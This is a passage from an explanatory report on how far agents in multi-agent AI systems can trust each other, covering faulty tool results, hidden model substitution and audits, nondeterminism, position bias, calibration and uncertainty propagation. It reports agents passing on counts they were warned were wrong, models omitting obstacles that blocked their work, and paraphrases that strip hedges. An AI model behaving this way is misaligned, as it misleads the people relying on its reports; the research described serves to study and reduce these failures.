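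Agents also pass on results that they have good reason to doubt. In a second experiment, Dip and colleagues had agents count records in a catalogue that silently misapplied some of the filters. The seven open-weight models reported a wrong count in 74% of these runs. When the surrounding software detected the fault and attached a warning to the result, they still reported a wrong count in 70%. Only 40% of those wrong answers mentioned the warning, so most would have reached a client as plain numbers. Also allowing agents to answer that the count "cannot be determined" cut the rate to 18%, although it ranged from zero to 59% for individual models. Among the newer GPT-5.6 models, the warning alone cut Sol's rate of wrong counts from 89% to 11% but didn't help Luna, whose rate went from 59% to 63%.

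Part of the problem is that agents have no instructions for when a tool call goes wrong. Sethi and colleagues read the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents, and none included instructions for responding to a tool error or an unusable result. When they required the model to start each answer with a line stating whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED, dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%.

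Other instructions did much less. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value, which lowered false answers from 17% to 14% overall but did not reduce them for partial results. Kraishan asked two models to check after every call whether the result matched their expectations, and they noticed no more faults than before. The likely reason is that an instruction can change how an agent handles a problem it can find by looking, such as a placeholder or an empty field, but nothing in a truncated table shows that half of the rows are missing.

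The newest models still leave out obstacles they meet. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. That fits the pattern in the other studies, since an agent that can't find a file has usually seen the error. The increase in omissions also means that disclosure doesn't automatically improve as models become more capable.

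OpenAI can add such instructions because it runs Codex. The manufacturer can't edit the prompt of the supplier's stock agent, but it can ask in its own message, for example, whether the lookup succeeded, which warehouses the count covers and when the database was last updated. The agent may still get the answers wrong, but it would have to ignore a direct question to leave this information out.

### A weaker model behind the same service

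The client can't inspect the model either, and the provider has a reason to economise on it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles Heel of Distributed Multi-Agent Systems*, studied what happens when a provider charges for one model and secretly runs a cheaper one. They ran seven frameworks for agent teams on GPT-4o and replaced the model in one role at a time with a weaker one from Meta's Llama family. The tasks covered programming, mathematics, general knowledge and creative writing.

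The damage depended mostly on which role got the weaker model. On programming tasks, using a weaker model in the role responsible for the code lowered performance by 20% in the AgentVerse framework, 78% in Reflexion and 79% in Multi-Agent Debate. Weaker models in other roles did little harm, and weaker debaters improved the results of Multi-Agent Debate. Similarly, a weaker model in the agent that reads orders could turn 400 bearings into 40 and spoil every later step, while one that only tidied up the final confirmation would do much less harm.

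Contrary to the trend, CrewAI kept working on programming tasks even with the weakest model, Llama 2 7B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this model's replies were so badly formatted that the framework couldn't read them, and another agent supplied the final answer. If so, the unreadable replies did less harm than readable but wrong ones would have.

These models are old, and the biggest drops in performance are weak evidence about a substitution that a provider might try today. Llama 2 7B dates from 2023, and Zhang and colleagues limited its replies to 500 tokens, against 2,000 for the others, so some of its answers may have been cut short. With the stronger Llama 3.1 70B, performance generally fell by less than 10%, even in the more fragile frameworks. A provider who wants to save money without losing customers would presumably choose a substitute closer to the original.

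Small differences like these are hard to detect from results. Suppose the supplier advertises a model that gives the stock agent 95% accuracy, but sends one request in ten to a cheaper model that gives it 70%. The overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%, so a buyer can expect 185 right answers out of 200 instead of 190. An agent that always used the advertised model would get 185 or fewer right about 8% of the time by chance, so that result is only weak evidence that the supplier used a cheaper model.

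Newer work therefore examines the text of the responses. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a dishonest provider might evade an audit, for instance by recognising test questions or randomly mixing the outputs of two models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also covers a subtler change, in which the provider serves the right model but compresses it to 4 bits per parameter. A provider may do this to save money, without intending to cheat anyone, but the compression can still alter the answers.

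*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method for detecting when a provider substitutes a different model on only some requests, and tests it on 143,955 responses from real services. The method measures how surprising each response would be if the advertised model had written it. Legitimate settings, such as higher randomness, shift this measure for all responses together, whereas a substitute model produces individual responses that remain unusual for the advertised model under any setting.

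These audits check companies that sell access to a named model, so they are hard to apply to remote agents. The manufacturer doesn't know which model the stock agent is supposed to use, because the Agent Card has no field for it, and a reply like "500 in stock" is too short for a statistical test. The supplier could audit its own model provider and publish the result, but the manufacturer would have to trust the supplier's report.

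### Lost connections and retries

A remote agent can also drop out mid-job because its server crashes or its owner ends the service. Zhang and colleagues simulated this in three frameworks by disconnecting an agent at a chosen point and reconnecting it some calls later. They report the worst of three runs for each setting. Camel had no way to handle a failed call and completed tasks only when the interruption came at the latest point tested. ChatDev, which retries failed calls, still completed some tasks in most settings. So did AgentVerse, which retries and then passes on an empty reply so that the other agents can continue. When the number of retries exceeded the length of the interruption, both frameworks completed all their tasks.

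AgentVerse's method keeps the job going, but it can hide a failure that would otherwise be obvious. If the stock agent is unreachable and the orchestrator receives an empty reply, the orchestrator must interpret it as "no answer" and not "no stock".

Retrying works well for faults that clear up on their own. If each new attempt has a 50% chance of success, as Kaynar and colleagues assumed for timeouts, at least one of three retries will succeed in 87.5% of cases (1 − 0.5³). According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), Google's Agent Development Kit has an optional plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and guides the model in reflecting on the error. LangChain, another framework, has similar components.

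Only a visible failure triggers a retry, and retrying doesn't help when a database returns the same wrong count every time. Dip and colleagues sent every call twice as a precaution, but 74% of answers on their catalogue task were still wrong, the same as without the precaution.

Repeating a call can also do harm when the call changes something in the world. In the same study, sending every call twice repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run. If the orchestrator orders 400 bearings and the connection breaks before the confirmation arrives, it can't tell whether the supplier received the order. If it sends the order again, 800 bearings may arrive. The usual remedy is to give each order a unique number so that the supplier's software can recognise a duplicate, but this works only if the software checks the number.

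### Would an agent without tools be more trustworthy?

An agent that reports stock counts needs a database, even though tools can fail in many ways. Sethi and colleagues point out that live readings, current statuses and private records change after a model's training, so a tool is the only way to get them. Without a database, the agent would have to guess or decline. Declining every time would avoid misleading the manufacturer, but it would also forgo the £180 per order that an agent with a 92% success rate brings in.

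For facts that don't change, it is less clear that an agent should rely on a tool. A standard type 6204 bearing has a bore of 20 mm, and many catalogues list it, so a model may well remember it. Sethi and colleagues cite research in which altered search results overrode a model's correct memory, and other work in which poor search results led to worse answers than no search. An agent that always accepts its tool's answers will be right exactly as often as the tool is. If the agent's memory of bearing sizes is right 97% of the time and the supplier's catalogue only 90%, the agent would do better without the catalogue.

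The agent would do better still by using both sources. If they fail independently, both are right in 0.97 × 0.90 = 87.3% of cases and both are wrong in 0.3%. Two wrong sources will seldom give the same wrong size, so the agent can be almost certain of a size they agree on. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, and the agent can check a third source or tell the client. Real sources are less independent, since a misprint in a popular catalogue may also have been in the training data. The gain also depends on the agent comparing the two and reporting any conflict, and the experiments with warnings suggest that many agents would just pass on the catalogue's number.

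## Random variation and bias in an agent's answers

An agent can give different answers to the same question, even when it has the same tools. Suppose the manufacturer needs a special-order bearing that takes 30 days to arrive, and the orchestrator asks the stock agent for a delivery time. The agent might reply 24 days, then 31 when asked again a minute later. Averaging several replies reduces the random error but doesn't remove bias, which is error in the same direction every time.

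### Why answers change between runs

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the model gives Leeds 55% and Hull 45% when the stock agent is choosing which warehouse to query. The agent will query Hull in almost half of its runs and get a different count. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a single draw like this can change a tool call and, through its result, everything the agent does afterwards.

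The *temperature* setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, each token's probability is proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its probability at temperature 1. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of Leeds from 55% to about 60%, and at zero the software takes the most probable token. That should produce the same output every time, but on a shared server the output often varies.

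The differences come from rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The number of requests a server processes together affects how the chip splits up long sums, and therefore how it rounds them. A client can't see how busy the server is, so the differences look random. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) showed that the common explanation, that a chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order, isn't the main cause, since the same matrix multiplication gives identical results when repeated 1,000 times.

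The lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the rounding, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work and describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program that many providers use to run models.

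An agent's answers can also vary when a server reuses earlier calculations. To save time, the server can store its calculations for the beginning of a request and reuse them when a later request begins the same way. This suits agents, which send their whole growing history at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested reuse on 80 multi-step tool tasks at temperature zero, sending one request at a time so that batching could not affect the results. Without reuse, repeated runs matched in every token. Reuse changed 37.4% of runs with a small Qwen model stored at 16 bits per parameter, and 82.5% with the same model compressed to 4 bits. A single different token counted as a change, so many of these runs may still have ended in the same result. On school mathematics problems, reuse corrected some wrong answers and made some right ones wrong, with no detectable net effect on accuracy.

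Rounding matters most when no next token is clearly the most likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it significantly shifted token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly affected those near 0 or 1. Rounding is therefore probably less likely to change a part number that an agent copies than its choice between two similar suppliers. Small differences can grow over long reasoning, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that reasoning models were especially sensitive to batch size and hardware.

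An unclear request adds variation because the agent may fill the gaps differently in each run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that clearer instructions improved the reliability of agents that operate a computer. Their runs could still differ, possibly because they followed different plans.

An agent's answers can also change because the facts have changed or because its model has. Stock counts of 500 on Monday and 120 on Wednesday may both be right. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) lists changing search results and changes to hosted models among the reasons an experiment with agents may not be repeatable. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, warn that providers update such models "sometimes silently". Even when a provider announces a change, the client of a remote agent may never hear about it. In *Humanity's First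 Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) left out Gemini 3.5 Flash because requests for it had begun to go to its successor before they ran their final tests. If the supplier's stock agent had used Gemini 3.5 Flash, the manufacturer would have been dealing with a different model under the same name.

### Separating bias from variance

Let each answer equal the truth plus two errors. The *bias* b is the same every time, and the random error averages zero with standard deviation σ, so its variance is σ². If the random errors are independent, the average of n answers has an expected squared error of

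b² + σ²/n.

The bias survives in full because every answer contains it. The random errors partly cancel, so their contribution shrinks as n grows.

Suppose the stock agent's delivery estimates are 3 days too short on average, with a standard deviation of 6 days. One answer then has an expected squared error of 3² + 6² = 45, which corresponds to a typical error of 6.7 days. Averaging nine answers reduces the expected squared error to 9 + 36/9 = 13, or a typical error of 3.6 days. Averaging 36 answers reduces it to 10, and averaging more cannot reduce it below 9, which corresponds to a typical error of 3 days.

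The orchestrator can also get a rough estimate of σ from the spread of the nine answers. It can't estimate b this way, because the spread is the same if every estimate is 3 days short. To find the bias, it has to compare the estimates with actual delivery times. After 36 orders, the average error has a standard error of 6/√36 = 1 day, so a bias of 3 days should be easy to detect.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested how averaging a model's answers affects variance and bias. They collected 320 answers to each question of a science exam from o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, and averaged the probabilities it gave to the answer options. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, and the bias did not change.

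They also found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Repetition should therefore help most on long tasks, but those take the most time and compute to repeat, and an agent often can't undo its actions and start again.

For some tasks, random variation is large enough to make a single result weak evidence about an agent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared many agent configurations on four tasks. Differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and the other 53.9% came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration.

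The formula assumes that the answers are independent. If the orchestrator repeats its question in the same conversation, the agent sees its earlier answer and may repeat it. Starting a new conversation each time the question is asked avoids this.

### Two meanings of "non-deterministic bias"

The phrase "non-deterministic bias" has no settled definition. It sounds like a contradiction, since bias is the part of the error that doesn't change. It can describe an agent that leans one way throughout a run but may lean the other way in the next. It can also describe an agent whose bias depends on something the receiver can't see, such as the order of the options in its prompt.

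In data analysis, an agent's bias can change from run to run. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gave 150 agents, running on Claude Sonnet and Opus, the same stock-exchange data and hypotheses. A single choice of method explained up to 95% of the variance between the agents' estimates for a hypothesis. In one case, computing a measure from absolute instead of signed values changed the median estimate from a fall of 0.6% a year to a rise of 1.6%. An agent that makes such a choice early will carry it through its whole report.

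Suppose the stock agent similarly starts each run by picking, with equal probability, one of two ways to estimate transport time. One makes its answers 3 days too short on average, and the other makes them 3 days too long. The random error within a run still has a standard deviation of 6 days. If the orchestrator collects all n answers in one run, they all share the same bias. If it starts a new run for each answer, the biases average out along with the random errors, and the expected squared error of the mean answer is (9 + 36)/n.

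| Answers averaged | All from one run | Each from a new run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 |
| 9 | 13 | 5 |
| 36 | 10 | 1.25 |
| no limit | 9 | 0 |

A bias that an agent picks at random on each run therefore behaves like noise, provided the receiver starts a new run for each answer. Real averages may not come as close to the truth, because the two biases won't always cancel exactly. In the stock-exchange study, human researchers proposed some methods that no AI agent did, so even a very large number of agents would have covered only part of the range of methods. Averaging a rise of 1.6% with a fall of 0.6% also gives a figure that neither method supports. A receiver would learn more by asking each agent which method it used.

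*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that separate runs often reached opposite conclusions about the same hypothesis, even after an AI auditor removed flawed analyses. However, the researchers deliberately varied the model and the framing of the prompt, so part of the disagreement came from biases that would recur with the same model and prompt.

*Position bias*, the tendency to prefer an option because of its place in a list, is the best-measured example of a bias determined by context. Norman and colleagues showed 21 models pairs of answers in both orders, at temperature zero, and asked which answer was better. A judge without position bias would choose each position half of the time. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B deviated from this by 19.2 percentage points, choosing one position about 69% of the time. It was also the most repeatable of the 16 models tested for consistency, scoring 0.992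 out of 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for repeatability and had a position bias of 12.5 points. Repeating the same question would have shown that these judges were consistent, but would not have revealed their position bias.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed little of this bias, with results within half a point of an even split. But *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) shows that an even split can hide order effects that run in both directions. Replaying 493 identical comparisons gave the same winner 98.6% of the time, whereas swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one set of questions and 8.5% in another. The model favoured the second option in the first set and had almost no overall preference in the other. A receiver therefore can't correct for position by subtracting a fixed amount, because the effect depends on the question.

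Other tasks produce much larger effects. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models choose the better of two summaries. When they had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent model and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

If the orchestrator lists the options, it can present them in both orders and treat a changed answer as a sign that the agent has no firm preference. It can't do this when a remote agent builds the list. Suppose the supplier's software always lists its own brand of bearing first, and the stock agent recommends that brand in ten runs out of ten. The orchestrator can't tell whether the agent recommended the bearing because it is the best or because it was listed first. If the software shuffled the list before every run, the position bias would become random variation, and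 the orchestrator could average it out. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) used shuffling to measure the effect of position on shopping agents, randomizing the order of eight products in each of 500 scenarios per product category.

Instructions can also bias an agent's answers in a consistent direction, and a finished report may show no sign of this. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave agents different personas (descriptions of who the agent was supposed to be). The personas led agents to draw different and often opposing conclusions from the same data, in line with the personas' beliefs. Yet 86% of the reports passed a separate AI's review of their methods, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts. If a supplier instructs its stock agent to be optimistic about delivery dates, the manufacturer will probably discover the bias only when deliveries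 arrive late.

### Right once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model gets a question right every time, whereas most tests report how often it is right on a single try. Their exam has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that change details like names, layout or the order of clauses. Every model answered each question six times, without tools.

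The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their probability of getting all of 16 answers right, four to each question in a family, averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some drop is inevitable when a single error among 16 counts as failure. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would get all 16 right in only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of families. The actual average is much higher because errors concentrate on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed in all six runs, and half from questions it got right in only some runs.

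The balance differs greatly between models, as these figures for single questions show.

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right four times in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% |

Almost all of Astra's errors are the same on every try, so a client would gain almost nothing by asking it again. Luna, a smaller model, is often right on one try and wrong on the next, so a client that could recognise a right answer would benefit from retrying.

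Rewording a question can reveal errors that repeating it would miss. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the question families with any error had errors on only one of the four variants, while the model answered the other three correctly in all six runs. An agent that has answered nearly identical requests correctly may therefore still get the next one wrong. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which suggests that different models can share a bias.

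The exam probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary requests. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, and misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers. On text alone, the nine best models got all 16 answers right in 83% to 97% of families. The results also don't show that people are more dependable, because individual people got 91% of the original questions right and nobody asked them the same question six times.

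### Why determinism isn't enough

A provider could try to remove variation in an agent's answers by fixing the model version, the random draws and the rounding. The agent would then give the same answer whenever it had the same input, but that answer could still be wrong every time.

In the delivery example, suppose the provider freezes one of the stock agent's possible answers to each question, and the frozen answers are no better than typical ones. Each answer still has an expected squared error of 45. Averaging nine independent answers would reduce this to 13, but averaging nine identical answers leaves it at 45. Freezing has made the random error part of the bias, so the orchestrator can no longer reduce it by asking again.

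Some recent agents already get nearly the same results on every run. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 computer tasks. The model got the same score in all five runs on 48 of the tasks, but it never earned full credit on six. Qwen 3 8B, the most repeatable judge in tests by Norman and colleagues, picked the better answer only 64.5% of the time on a benchmark with objectively correct answers, where guessing would give about 50%.

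Determinism also removes a useful warning sign. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 runs of four models. When repeated runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, the agents were right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. With four or more sequences, they were right 41% to 65% of the time. An orchestrator that sees the stock agent's answers vary between runs therefore has a reason to check them.

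Agreement between runs is least dependable as a sign of a right answer when the question is hard. Models behaved consistently in 61 cases on hard questions, and 52 of those counted as wrong. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the study defined hard questions as ones models mostly got wrong, and some of the 52 may reflect strict grading. Still, agreement on these questions was no longer evidence that the answer was right.

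A provider can't control everything that affects an agent. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a fixed random seed can't stop a database row from changing or a web service from timing out. The stock agent could therefore still give two answers to the same question.

Determinism is most useful for finding errors. A developer who can reproduce a wrong answer exactly can trace it to a tool call or a line in the prompt. A tester can change one detail and attribute any difference in the answer to that detail. For example, if an agent almost always picks the same option when a request is repeated exactly, but often picks a different one when the options are swapped, their order is very likely affecting its choice.

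## How far a receiving agent should believe a message

The orchestrator can't debug the stock agent or freeze its settings. It receives a message and has to decide how probable the claim in it is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when evidence arrives, can be written in terms of odds:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false).

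Suppose a supplier is initially as likely as not to be able to deliver 400 bearings by Friday. The stock agent, asked whether it can, answers correctly 90% of the time, whichever answer is true. A yes is 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely if the supplier can deliver as if it can't, so a yes raises the odds from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1, or 90%. If a second agent of the same accuracy checks for itself and also says yes, the odds rise to 81 to 1, or 98.8%. If the second agent copied the first, it would have said yes whether or not the supplier could deliver, so its report multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 90%.

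Often a receiver knows only that the second agent may have copied the first. If the chance of copying is 50%, the second agent's yes is 0.95/0.55 ≈ 1.7 times as likely when the supplier can deliver as when it can't, and it raises the probability that the supplier can deliver from 90% to 94.0%. A disagreement keeps its full weight, because a copy can't disagree. If two equally accurate agents contradict each other, the orchestrator is left at even odds.

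A sender's overall success rate can hide how often it wrongly says yes. Suppose the stock agent says yes in 95% of the cases where the supplier can deliver and in 20% of the cases where it can't, so a yes is 4.75 times as likely when the supplier can deliver. For common parts, which the supplier can deliver 80% of the time, a yes raises that probability to 95%. For rare parts, which it can deliver 20% of the time, a yes raises it only to 54%, far below the 80% at which buying breaks even. The 92% in the orchestrator's records is instead the share of yeses that turned out right, so it already reflects how often the supplier could deliver the parts in those orders and applies only to a similar mix of parts.

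The orchestrator therefore needs to know how accurate the sender is on this kind of question and whether its report is independent of the others. It usually knows neither about a remote agent. Suppose the stock agent's accuracy is equally likely to be 90% or 60%, and the orchestrator starts from even odds. A yes from the stock agent then raises the probability to 75%, the average of the two, and buying would lose money on average.

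### Stated confidence

A sender could spare the receiver some of this work by stating how confident it is. The receiver can take that number at face value only if the sender is *calibrated*, which means that a share p of the claims it makes with confidence p are correct, for every value of p. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

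ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|,

where nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N is the total. Suppose the stock agent gives 100 answers with 95% confidence and gets 80 right, and gives another 100 with 70% confidence and gets 65 right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the error is 10 points. A buyer with these records can correct for the overconfidence by reading 95% as 80%.

A calibrated sender can still be fairly uninformative. The stock agent's reports were right 97.5% of the time for common parts and 70% for specialist parts, or 92% overall. If it attached "92%" to every report, it would be perfectly calibrated, and the orchestrator would buy every time and gain an average of £180 per report. If it attached "97.5%" or "70%" depending on the part, it would also be calibrated, and the orchestrator could skip the specialist parts and gain an average of £210 per report.

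Researchers usually measure this ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

By this measure, stated confidence can be a poor guide. In *PropUQ-MAS*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it on the final answers of four-agent teams using open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The AUROC averaged 0.59 and ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 across 27 combinations of model, task and topology. Stronger models may do better. Confidence expressed in words has similar problems. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which phrases such as "I think" and "probably" did not reliably match the model's internal certainty.

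### How doubt gets lost

Even a well-calibrated warning can't help the receiving agent if another agent removes it before passing the message on. In the telephone-game experiment with the library article, hedges mostly disappeared within one to three steps. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss directly by having five models reword single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One radiologist had written that a lung disease might explain an empty space behind the breastbone, and a model's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause.

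The level of certainty changed in 30% to 49% of outputs, depending on the model, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse for the medical sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Half of the radiology sentences were chosen because they contained a hedge, which left more room for certainty to rise than to fall, but reports with hedges are also the ones where losing them matters. Telling the models to preserve certainty reduced the changes but did not eliminate them, and always choosing the most probable token made them more frequent.

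Suppose the stock agent writes "probably 500, but last night's update failed", and such reports are right 70% of the time. The orchestrator shortens this to "500 in stock" for an agent that approves purchases. If the approving agent assumes the usual 92% accuracy, it will expect to gain £180 on average by buying, but it will lose £150 on average.

Doubt can also get lost without any rewording, because many messages have no place for it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses one of three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, and in another 36%, 34% and 30%. The entropy of the choice, −Σ p ln p, is 0.23 nats in the first case and 1.10 in the second, almost the maximum for three options. The agent sends the same query both times, so the search tool can't distinguish a firm choice from a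 near-tie.

A receiver may trust a complete, correctly formatted query, data field or answer more than the sender's evidence justifies, which has been called *confidence laundering*. For example, a stock agent unsure which of two similar part numbers is right has to query the database with one of them. The count that comes back looks as precise as any other, and the orchestrator never learns that the agent was unsure which part to look up.

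Shi and colleagues argue that adding a confidence score solves only part of the problem. An orchestrator can't tell from a score of 60% whether the part number was ambiguous or the database was out of date. It should clarify the request in the first case and ask for a fresh count in the second. They propose passing on part of the model's *hidden state*, the internal numbers from which it computes its next token.

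Preliminary evidence suggests that a sending agent's hidden state conveys its uncertainty better than its written answer does. In one experiment, a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters answered each question 20 times after a web search, and was labelled uncertain when its answers varied in meaning. A predictor that received the model's hidden state recovered these labels better than one that received the answer alone, the answer with a score, or the answer with a description of the uncertainty. But the labels measure how much the answers varied, not whether they were right, so the hidden state might not reveal a consistent bias.

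### Carrying uncertainty through a team

Several methods try to keep track of uncertainty as messages pass between agents. PropUQ-MAS, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, estimates the probability r that each output is wrong:

r = 1 − (1 − u) × Π (1 − αₚrₚ).

Here u is the probability that the agent makes a mistake of its own, rₚ is the estimated risk of each message it received, and αₚ is how far it accepted that message, from 0 to 1. The product Π runs over all incoming messages. In words, the output is right only if the agent makes no mistake of its own and adopts none from other agents.

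In one of their examples, the question is how many hours each of four painters worked. Two agents wrongly divide the correct 189 hours by four. Their estimated risks are 0.20 and 0.30, and the agent that writes the final answer accepts both messages at 0.90. It accepts the correct message, with a risk of 0.05, at only 0.30. It gives its own wrong answer a risk of just 0.10, but the formula yields

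1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.18) × (1 − 0.27) × (1 − 0.015) = 0.469.

The agents report their own acceptance scores. When Liu and colleagues checked these scores on incorrect messages, receivers repeated the error in 5% of cases at the lowest reported acceptance and 97% at the highest. But setting every score to 1 usually lowered the AUROC by only about 0.01, so most of the benefit came from counting the senders' risk at all.

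The formula suits inputs that must all be right, such as the order reader's quantity and the stock agent's count, but is less suited to several answers to the same question. Suppose two independent agents, each right 90% of the time, agree that the supplier can deliver. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives a 1.2% chance that they are wrong. For an orchestrator that accepts both messages and makes no mistakes of its own, PropUQ-MAS gives a risk of 1 − 0.9² = 19%, because the formula doesn't account for their agreement. The result may still help to rank answers by risk, which is what AUROC tests, but the orchestrator shouldn't use it as a probability when deciding whether to buy.

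Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) point out another limitation of PropUQ-MAS in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. A riskier message can never lower the receiver's estimated risk, even though a receiver that notices an error may check its own work more carefully. The researchers retested the method on teams using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and got mixed results. When several agents reported to one that wrote the final answer, PropUQ-MAS beat that agent's own uncertainty score in 11 of 18 comparisons, and in five of six with the largest model.

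An alternative, IE-Prop, learns from past runs how an exchange between two agents changes the risk of error, with one estimate for when the sender is correct and another for when it is wrong. It then weights the two estimates by the sender's estimated risk. On average, its AUROC was about 0.05 higher than that of a model that read only the receiver's output. However, it needs past runs whose answers are known to be right or wrong, and it can score a message only after the receiver has responded.

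UMAS, by Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UMAS*, uses the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens it writes. An agent's confidence c is the logarithm of the probability of its whole response, so it is negative, and values closer to zero mean more confidence. When an agent revises its answer after reading other agents' messages, UMAS mixes its old and new confidence:

updated confidence = (1 − w) × old confidence + w × confidence in the new response.

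The weight w is higher when the other agents were more confident than this one. Suppose reading one message raises an agent's confidence from −20 to −8. If the other agent's confidence was −10, w is 0.62 and the updated confidence is −12.5. If it was −30, w is 0.38 and the updated confidence is −15.5, because UMAS gives less weight to a change prompted by a less confident agent. The uncertainty of the whole run is the negative of the average confidence over all agents and rounds.

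On debates and on DyLAN, a framework that changes the team during the task, about two-thirds of the gain came from averaging over all the messages instead of scoring only the last one. Using UMAS to pick the least uncertain of five debates also raised accuracy by 12.6 points on a set of mathematics questions. But because UMAS measures confidence rather than truth, it can't detect an error that every agent makes confidently, as Li and colleagues note.

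*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the idea of passing on hidden states. The sender transmits a list of possible answers, each with a weight and a compressed piece of hidden state. When new evidence arrives, a trained program adjusts the weights, so an answer that started in second place can move to first. On yes/no questions, a Qwen3 model using LProp got 83.1% right, compared with 78.7% for the best rival method. The full version also ended with more right answers than versions that passed on only probabilities or a 128-token text summary. This is better evidence for passing on hidden states than the earlier experiment provided.

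The methods differ most in the access they need to each agent.

| Method | What the agents must supply | Models tested | Average AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PropUQ-MAS | stated confidence or token probabilities, plus acceptance scores | Qwen3 4B and 8B, Gemma 3 12B | 0.59 to 0.65 |
| UMAS | token probabilities | GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout | 0.64 to 0.74 |
| LProp | hidden states and answer scores | Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B | 0.60 to 0.75 |

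The gains aren't directly comparable because the baselines and tasks differ. The gain for PropUQ-MAS is over the final agent's stated confidence, while the gains for UMAS and LProp are over the best competing method. All the models are also small or at least a year old.

A company that runs all of its agents on one open-weight model could use any of these methods, but the manufacturer can't get token probabilities or hidden states from the supplier's stock agent. LProp also has to be fitted to one particular model, so a different model at the manufacturer couldn't use hidden states from the supplier's model. The manufacturer could still use the version of PropUQ-MAS based on stated confidence, but the stock agent would have to include information about the risks in its own database. Simply asking the stock agent for a probability and a reason for any doubt would probably give the orchestrator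 most of the information it can get.

### Learning from contradictions

A receiver can also judge a sender by its past messages, even if it never learns the right answers, as long as several senders report on the same facts. Suppose the orchestrator has three sources and knows that one is wrong half the time and the other two are each wrong only 5% of the time, but not which is which. On a yes/no question, source A contradicts B and C. If the errors are independent, the probability that A is the unreliable source rises from 33% to 83%. If A contradicts both again on a second question, it rises to 98%.

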